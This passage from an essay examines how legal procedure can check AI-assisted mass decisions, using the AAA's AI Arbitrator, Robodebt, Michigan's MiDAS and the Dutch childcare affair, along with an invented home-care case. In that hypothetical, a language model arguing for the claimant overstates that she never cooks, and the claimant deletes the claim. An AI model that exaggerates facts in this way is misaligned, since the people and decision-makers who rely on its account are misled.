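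The parties can correct what the system read but not how it reasons. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* confirms that they see neither the analysis of the issues nor the draft award. Suppose a builder's email reads "we will look at the cracks", and the system summarises it correctly but treats it as an admission of fault. The builder first learns of this inference from the final award, when the rules allow only clerical, typographical and calculation errors to be corrected. This draft differs from the ones arbitrators have never shown to parties, a practice the AAA could cite in its defence. An ordinary draft contains the arbitrator's own thinking, whereas this one gives her an assessment from another source that neither party has had a chance to answer.

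The AAA describes the system's role in two slightly different ways. Under its rules, both parties consent to the system making a "preliminary decision", while the AAA states on its website that the system "does not make case decisions on its own". Both can be true, but the rules describe the human reviewer's position better, because she starts her final review from a complete answer. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er says her task shifts from deciding the case afresh to assessing a machine's reasoning. He also warns that the system, which the AAA trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards, may suppress arguments that those awards didn't contain.

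How closely the human checks the draft therefore matters a great deal. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* objects that the AAA has given no firm guidance on this. The rules require the arbitrator to review the draft and work diligently, but they don't specify how much of the underlying evidence she must read. Separate AAA guidance from March 2025 tells arbitrators to check AI outputs against primary sources, but the parties have no way to know whether their arbitrator did.

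So far there are hardly any results. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA advertises cases that are 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper, but its figures are best treated as forecasts. It gives no case count, and it had already published the same figure for speed in October 2025, from early testing, before the first real case could begin. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a different claim by the AAA, that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would save about 40–50% of the time. For a case with no counterclaim, the standard deadlines in the rules add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting extensions or the time for the parties' comments.

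Courts have also begun to consider whether an arbitrator can delegate too much to AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI. In California, a customer of the games company Valve asked a federal court to cancel an award, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced" his authority to AI. The court had not ruled when Globes' *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?* described the case. Parties who use the AAA's system agree to its role in advance, so they would find this argument harder to make. But a human who signed drafts without checking them would still be doing less than the parties had agreed to.

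Consent matters even more outside business disputes. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, in which one side usually writes the contract. An employee who accepts an arbitration clause on her first day of work has consented in a much weaker sense than two construction companies that can read the rules and refuse. In Canada, ADR Chambers (2026) already offers a similar service for small disputes. The AI system makes the findings and reaches a decision, and a human confirms that the reasoning is sound.

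Hale could not use either scheme against her county, and a documents-only procedure would suit her badly anyway, because no document describes her bad days. Still, letting people check a system's summary of their own case is useful, and other procedures could easily adopt it.

### Hale's case from notice to correction

Most of these proposals concentrate on the person who complains. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for a second look by someone impartial, with published timelines and remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". That would help people who received the same wrong decision as Hale and never objected. A full procedure for her renewal could combine his proposal with the others:

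| Step | Who acts | What the file records | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a proposed cut | County | Form, score, points and model version | Citron; the workshop |
| Answer | Hale, with a helper if she wants one | Her own words, and a summary she has approved | Crawford and Schultz; American Arbitration Association |
| A case on each side | Two copies of a language model; Hale corrects hers | Instructions, arguments and corrections | Alfrink; research on debate |
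| Provisional view | Caseworker | Hours and reasons, before she opens the arguments | Green's work on human oversight |
| Decision and reasons | Caseworker | Final hours, and why she followed or departed from the score | Citron |
| Independent review | Someone outside the county | New evidence, the result and the cause of any error | Crawford and Schultz; Abiri |
| Correction of the system | County, under outside supervision | The fault, the files it affected and the change | Abiri; Alfrink |

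**Notice.** The county tells Hale that it proposes to cut her care to 20 hours. It gives her score of 38, the cut-off of 40 and last year's score of 41, and explains that the answer on meals lowered her score by three points. Her care stays at 32 hours until the procedure ends.

**Answer.** Hale telephones and describes her bad days. A language model summarises the call as "sometimes has difficulty with heavy pans". Hale reads the summary and changes it to "cannot lift a pan on bad days". From the first version alone, the caseworker would have thought the problem was minor.

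**A case on each side.** One copy of the model argues that Hale should get 20 hours, and another argues that she should get 32. Both follow instructions that the county publishes. The copy on Hale's side writes that she never cooks. Hale deletes this claim because she does cook on good days, and the exaggeration would make the rest of her case less believable. Her review of the argument is a second check that the AAA's parties do not get.

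**Provisional view.** The caseworker reads the form and Hale's answer, but not the arguments. The county can't fully hide the score from her, because Hale disputes it in the answer. She writes that Hale should keep 32 hours, because the form doesn't mention bad days and last year's file records two dropped pans.

**Decision and reasons.** The caseworker then reads the arguments. The copy arguing for the cut points out that the nurse's visit is more recent than the dropped pans. This persuades her, and she decides on 20 hours. She has to explain in the letter why she now relies on the score and why Hale's account of her bad days did not change her mind.

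**Independent review.** Hale asks for a review by an office that the county neither pays nor manages. The reviewer calls Hale's doctor before she reads the score or the arguments, and the doctor confirms that on many days Hale can't lift a pan. The reviewer corrects the answer on meals, the model returns 41, and Hale keeps her 32 hours. The reviewer also sees from the file that the caseworker had the right answer at first and changed it after reading the argument for the cut.

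**Correction of the system.** The reviewer reports that the form asks whether people can cook but not how often they can. Suppose 35 of the 400 people who dropped a band last year have conditions that vary from day to day and lost points on this question. The county contacts all 35 instead of waiting for them to complain. It also drafts a better question and tests it on old files. Because a new question changes who gets care, the county publishes the draft for comment before using it.

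Nobody has tested a procedure like this as a whole. In the example, the machine-made argument caused a mistake that the reviewer had to undo. Debate also introduced some errors in the experiments with human judges, though it corrected more, and people without the energy to ask for a review would be left with those errors. A county that uses the machine-made arguments should therefore compare its caseworkers' first and final views with the reviewers' findings, and stop using the arguments if they do more harm than good. It would also have to find the staff time, and might have to limit the full procedure to large cuts.

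### Recording disagreement between the human and the AI system

Comparing first and final views requires a record of every disagreement, but deciders have little reason to publish one. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties to AAA cases would be interested to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI system's decision in each case. At present they can't tell, because they never see the draft. The AAA could publish overall figures without releasing any drafts. If arbitrators changed the result in none of the first 200 cases, future parties might reasonably ask how much the human review added.

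Hale's file would record that the score pointed to 20 hours, that the caseworker first chose 32 and then 20, and that the reviewer restored 32. Across many files, such records show where each decider goes wrong. Suppose caseworkers depart from the score in 60 of 1,000 files, and an outside reviewer who gathers new evidence finds that the caseworker was right in 40 of them and the score in 20. If most of the 20 concern people who live with relatives, the caseworkers may be misjudging how much help those people receive. The outside reviewer would also need to check a sample of the other 940 files in the same way.

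When the caseworker departs from a language model's recommendation, the model could write a short objection as well as register the difference. It might object, for example, that the file contains no medical evidence about bad days. Such objections should be kept because they may be useful evidence. This one would give the reviewer a reason to call Hale's doctor, and a series of bad objections would reveal a fault in the model.

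The county should check an objection before acting on it, because a model can write a fluent objection to almost anything, and its stated reasons may not be what led to its recommendation. The objection should go to the reviewer, not back to the caseworker, who might give in to save time. A fixed rule should also determine when the model objects. If managers asked for objections only when caseworkers were generous, caseworkers would be pushed towards cuts, so the model should object just as readily when a caseworker grants fewer hours than the model recommended.

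None of this depends on the model being owed a hearing. The right to be heard protects people whose interests a decision affects, and Hale would lose 12 hours of care a week. Someone who believed that an AI system has interests of its own would have to argue for that separately, and then show that the decision about Hale's care affects those interests.

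## Where legal procedure fits machine-assisted decisions badly

In the invented procedure, Hale keeps her 32 hours because she objects. The 35 others who lost points on the same question get a second look only because the county contacts them, a step that most legal procedure lacks. Its guarantees belong to individuals who have a case to argue. The argument for extending them to AI-assisted decisions runs roughly as follows:

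1. There is one identifiable decision for the person to challenge.
2. Errors are individual, so correcting a person's file corrects the error.
3. People will object when a decision wrongs them.
4. The person and the deployer can argue on roughly equal terms.
5. The errors that the procedure corrects are worth its cost.
6. Notice, a hearing, reasons and review will therefore protect people from a system's errors.

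These premises fit criminal sentences fairly well, but mass decisions about benefits much less well. A judge announces a sentence on a particular day, the defendant has a lawyer, and someone who faces eleven years in prison has a strong reason to object.

### Harm before any decision

Many unemployed Australians have to use a phone app to report their efforts to find work. When the system records a failure, they can get demerits and lose their payments until they comply. Carney (2026) reports in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that 194,670 of the 641,135 people under these rules had their payments suspended in one quarter. Only about 50 decisions a quarter end someone's payments permanently.

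The tribunal that reviews government decisions generally considers only completed ones, and demerits and suspensions don't count as complete. People get suspended payments back once they comply, but someone living below the poverty line may miss the rent in the meantime. The software also counted a 28-day deadline from the day a person missed a contact, rather than from the day they were first notified, as the law required. Carney cites an estimate that this put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments.

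The EU's highest court dealt with a similar gap by treating a credit score as a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. That works if a single output causes most of the harm. But Hale lost her hours partly because of how the county worded a question about meals, how many points it gave the question, and where it set the cut-off. The county made those choices before she applied and didn't announce them in any letter.

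### One fault in thousands of files

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their wages. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so her 13 truthful reports of no income would look false. Unless she could explain the difference, the government would claim she owed it money. According to Carney, the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten recipients had a stable income.

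*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), which approved compensation for the victims, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney gives a higher count of 526,000 people. At its peak, the scheme raised about 20,000 debts a week, as many as officials had previously raised in a year.

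On paper, the victims had most of the guarantees Hale would want. They received letters about the discrepancy, with an invitation to explain it. They could ask for an internal review, then go to an independent tribunal, and the Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme.

The letters put the burden of proof on recipients, for income as far back as 2010–11. The department wanted people to use its website and at one stage deliberately left phone numbers off the notices. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people couldn't reply because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Internal reviewers were little help. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of them admitted she had never read an important tribunal ruling against the scheme.

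The tribunal worked for many of the people who reached it. It rejected averaging in 424 cases, according to the official inquiry's count, which Shorten gave in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. But the department neither followed these rulings nor appealed against them. An appeal would have moved a case from private hearings to public ones, and Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the government avoided appeals for this reason. The government also didn't tell every tribunal member about the rulings, which may help explain why 114 other decisions accepted averaging (The Canberra Times, *Like reading your own obituary*).

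The Ombudsman examined the whole scheme and wrongly concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar mistake between 2013 and 2015, when it accused people of unemployment fraud. It could spread someone's earnings over a whole quarter and then treat a week without reported income as a lie. When the state later reviewed the fraud findings, it found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the system alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had taken some part. The people involved left many errors in place, but the gap between the two rates doesn't measure what they contributed,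 because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

People accused of fraud in Michigan had a right to respond and to appeal. However, the system often sent its questions to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and it treated a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Many learned of the accusation only when the state seized their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

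The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that a fault affecting thousands of people can lie outside the software. The tax authority used risk scores to select families for checks, but the worst of the damage came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent who had paid slightly too little of her own share of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit. Parents appealed, but the highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The state has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An audit of the risk model alone would have missed the problem, because the reading was equally harsh however officials chose the families.

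### Who appeals, and what reversals reveal

Carney calculates that about one robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. People had to complete an internal review first, and many didn't know enough about how their debt had been calculated to see that it was wrong.

Appeals are also uncommon in American health insurance. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, in 2024 private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme refused about four million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and insurers reversed about 81% of those appealed. In plans sold through HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed.

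Online platforms show the same pattern. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept YouTube's reviewers at home, the company let software remove more videos without a human check. YouTube removed over 11 million videos in three months. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and about half of their appeals succeeded. The European Commission has reported that platforms reversed about 30% of the moderation decisions that EU users have challenged through the platforms' complaint systems since 2024.

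| Setting | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | About 12% | About 81% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |
| YouTube, spring 2020 | Under 3% | About 50% |
| Robodebt | About 0.05% | About 79% of rulings on averaging |

Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about four in five of the refusals that people appeal, but this rate doesn't show how many of all their refusals are wrong. Of every 100 refusals, people appeal 12 and insurers reverse about ten. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 10%, if the 88 that nobody contests were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. Even the lower figure assumes that every reversal corrects a mistake, and insurers reverse some refusals because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

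People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't, so the reversal rate may overstate the overall error rate. They may also be healthier, better educated or less frightened, which has little to do with the strength of their case. For Robodebt, the reversal rate understated the error rate. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), in the Federal Court of Australia, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. Practically all such debts were therefore unlawful, including those of people who never complained, but the tribunal rejected averaging only about four times in five.

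Reversal rates can also hide a fault because they combine different kinds of case. Green Left's *Administrative Appeals Tribunal* reported that the tribunal had set aside 960 of 2,699 decisions on welfare debts, or 36%. An official who saw only the overall rate would not have guessed that one common method of calculating debts was unlawful.

A change in the reversal rate is more informative. After YouTube began to rely more on software, its reversal rate roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, which is good evidence that the software removed too much. But finding the error rate among people who don't appeal requires checking a random sample of their cases.

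### Unequal parties

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished people who go to court once from "repeat players", such as insurers and government departments. A repeat player knows the rules and can tolerate losing a case. It can settle the cases that might set a bad precedent and fight the ones it expects to win. The Australian government did something similar when it accepted individual defeats and kept using the method.

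Automation increases this advantage because sending a demand costs a deployer almost nothing, while each person has to answer by hand. If finding old payslips and writing a reply takes five hours, a system that sends 20,000 letters a week takes up 100,000 hours of the public's time each week, equivalent to 2,500 people working full time. The deployer's accounts don't include this time.

Tribunals are supposed to be easier to use than courts, and Australians pay nothing to challenge a welfare decision. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) found that most applicants had no lawyer and that the tribunal took an average of 38 weeks to resolve a case, or about 16 weeks for welfare cases. Hale lost 12 hours of care a week, so she would miss 192 hours if she had to wait 16 weeks.

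An inquisitorial tribunal can reduce the inequality by gathering evidence itself, but only in the cases that people bring. Its members can telephone Hale's doctor and order the county to recalculate the score.

### What a hearing is worth

*Mathews v. Eldridge*, the source of the American test that weighs a safeguard's benefit against its cost, was itself about mass decisions. A government agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing a questionnaire and medical reports. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

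- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure gets it wrong, and how far the extra safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

The Court decided that a hearing after the decision was enough, partly because doctors' reports seemed a reliable basis for it. Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted.

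The test focuses on safeguards for the person in court, which can make individual hearings look like the only option, even though an audit may correct more errors. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, including 5,000 wrongful denials. People appeal 4% of these denials, or 200, and 70% of their appeals succeed, so appeals correct 140. If a single data fault causes 60% of the wrongful denials, then finding it through an audit, repairing it and reviewing the affected files again would correct 3,000.

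In general, appeals correct *E* × *a* × *s* errors, where *E* is the number of wrongful denials, *a* the share that people appeal and *s* the share of those appeals that succeed. The audit corrects *E* × *f*, where *f* is the share of errors that the fault causes. Appeals therefore correct more errors than the audit when *a* × *s* is greater than *f*. With the numbers above, people would have to appeal 86% of wrongful denials to match the audit.

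| What changes | Corrected by appeals | Corrected by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 | 3,000 |
| People appeal 40% of wrongful denials | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| The fault causes only 2% of the errors | 140 | 100 |
| People appeal 40%, and the fault causes 20% | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| The audit has a one in 30 chance of finding the fault | 140 | 100 on average |

Appeals do better when errors have many unrelated causes, when most people can and do object, or when auditors are unlikely to find the fault. Hale's county might meet the first condition if its mistakes come mainly from nurses who tick the wrong box on different questions.

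Appeals can also cost more per correction than an audit. Suppose people appeal 200 wrong denials and 800 correct ones, and each appeal costs the agency $400. The agency spends $400,000 to make 140 corrections, or about $2,860 per correction. If the audit and the extra work on the files cost $300,000, each correction the audit produces costs $100.

The figure of 3,000 depends on the agency reopening old files. If it only repairs the software, next year's applicants benefit but those 3,000 people don't, whereas an appeal at least helps the person who brings it. The audit also leaves 2,000 people with errors that the fault didn't cause, and some of their problems will be unique. Telling them that the system is now much more accurate would not answer their complaints.

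Appeals can also help auditors find the fault. If the people it affects appeal as often as others and succeed as often, the fault accounts for 84 of the 140 successful appeals. A clerk who recorded the cause of each reversal would notice the pattern. Auditors could also check a random sample of 400 decisions without waiting for anyone to appeal, and would expect to find about 20 wrongful denials, 12 of them caused by the same fault. Once the agency had removed the fault and corrected the 3,000 files, appeals would correct about 56 of the remaining 2,000 errors.

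### Objections to more procedure

A fair-looking procedure can make people accept a system that should not exist. For example, the government restarted Robodebt after the Ombudsman's favourable report in 2017 and kept it running for more than two years. Green's critique of human oversight describes a similar false reassurance. Abiri extends the worry to companies. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts and publishes its reasons, may make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify one company having so much power over public speech.

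However, removing the procedure would seldom remove the system. Without the tribunal, Robodebt's victims would have lost the few hundred rulings that showed the government had been told of the problem year after year. But a deployer shouldn't offer appeals as a substitute for asking whether its system is lawful and worth having, because someone who appeals against a A$2,000 debt gets a decision on that debt only, and nobody has to reconsider the method behind it.

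In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argued that lawyers keep adding procedural duties to American agencies with too little regard for the delay, and that well-funded opponents are best at using those duties. Caputo gives the example of an air-quality standard in which changing one number took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments.

Delay would also hurt people like Hale. Suppose the county required two machine-written arguments and an outside review before it approved any new application, and this added four weeks. Then 1,000 applicants who each needed 20 hours a week would together go without 80,000 hours of care. The county could avoid most of this harm by approving clear cases quickly and keeping the longer procedure for refusals and cuts. A person facing a proposed cut should keep their existing hours during the procedure, so that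 the delay costs the county money but doesn't interrupt the person's care. Quick approvals will let through some people who don't qualify, and the county would have to decide how many it can accept. Bagley's argument is mostly about regulation, where delay often favours companies that want to avoid a rule, and it applies less well to a woman who wants a telephone call before she loses her help with cooking.

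In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, another American law professor, argued that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better than a right to a human one. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of needing 32 hours, about 70% do need them. A model's calibration is easier to test and correct than a caseworker's prejudices. The research on bail supports Huq to some extent, since most of the judges in one city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

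Calibration isn't enough, though. If 70% of all applicants need 32 hours, a model that gives everyone a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish Hale from any other applicant. A more informative model still uses only what is on the form, so it can be wrong about her even if it is right about people with her answers in general. Checking calibration also requires knowing how many hours people really needed, which nobody records in home care. Huq's proposal is more convincing for predictions that later events can confirm. Even in home care, it is a good argument for giving people a right to a tested system as well as a right to speak.

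### Groups and representatives

A class action lets one court decide a question that thousands of people share. Robodebt's victims filed theirs in November 2019, the month the scheme ended and two months after the government received critical advice from its chief legal adviser. They settled for about A$112 million in 2021. A royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. In 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more.

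The new settlement combines a group remedy with individual ones. Many people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, which requires little or no evidence. Anyone who lost more can ask for an individual assessment. This seems a good model for other mass errors, because it pays people who can't face another argument with the government and lets those who suffered most claim more. But the settlement caps compensation for some kinds of harm, such as psychiatric illness (A$50,000), and reduces individual awards if they add up to more than the money available. It is also slow and expensive. Beach expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the case began, and up to A$60 million is set aside for administration.

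Charities and legal centres can act much earlier. Suppose a fault causes 60% of wrongful denials and a legal centre sees five wrongly denied clients. The chance that the fault affected at least three of them is about 68%, so a lawyer who compares their files may well notice it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consult such groups before changing the welfare system, consider a national phone line for them, and recognise their public role when deciding legal aid funding. A representative also needs the right to challenge a method directly, because otherwise the department can concede each client's case and keep using the method.

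Carney reports that Australia's tribunal has also changed. A new panel can issue more authoritative rulings, and the tribunal's leaders must refer systemic problems to ministers or department heads and publish the responses. He thinks remedies for individuals are now good but remedies for systemic faults are still inadequate, because the tribunal learns of a fault only if enough people apply. Fixing these faults also depends on agencies acting on what the tribunal tells them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that none had published a plan for learning from the tribunal's rulings. In October 2024, the social services department announced that it would recalculate some debts under its own interpretation of the law, although the tribunal had recently interpreted the law differently.

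### Audits

An auditor can review automated decisions without waiting for a complaint. The royal commission recommended that the government open its automated rules to independent experts and consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. Carney notes that it has still not proposed a law on automated decisions, and that the formula for sorting unemployed people into levels of help remains secret.

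Caputo proposes "deference to audit", which would reward agencies for auditing their AI systems. American courts would check whether an agency had tested its system against set standards, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. One evaluation could support many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. A significant change to the model could require new procedure.

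The Ombudsman's 2017 report suggests a limit to this idea. If Australia's tribunal had deferred to that report, it would have upheld debts that it rightly rejected. An auditor depends on what the agency hands over, and Wilson's conduct shows how an agency can mislead an auditor. Australian officials now have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, which should help. Even a good audit should never prevent someone from showing that the system got her case wrong. Auditors should also examine the law and the forms, because they would miss a problem like the Dutch one if they checked only the software.

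### AI help for people who appeal

The cheapest way to increase the number of appeals may be to let a language model write them. Free services such as Fight Health Insurance already draft letters to American insurers. In the invented example, if people appealed 20% of wrongful denials instead of 4%, appeals would correct 700 errors instead of 140. The audit still corrects far more, but appeals help people whose wrongful denials were not caused by the fault.

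The success rates that such services advertise are hard to interpret because, as with other reversal rates, people choose which denials to appeal. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, also acted against one company, DoNotPay, for advertising a "robot lawyer" without having tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

More appeals also mean more work for the agency. If people use the same tools to contest five times as many correct denials, the 1,000 appeals in the example become 5,000, and an agency that doesn't hire more staff will take longer to decide each one or let software reject them. People with better models may then win more often because their appeals are more persuasive. Agencies could reduce the work by grouping appeals by cause, so that 400 letters about the same question lead to one investigation.

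Models can also help with the other side of that work. A legal centre could use one to compare hundreds of decision letters and flag those that give the same unusual reason, for a volunteer to check. For a single appeal, the model is most useful if it prompts the right questions. Hale would gain less from a more eloquent letter about her bad days than from a prompt to ask her doctor to confirm them and to ask the county which answer lost her the three points.
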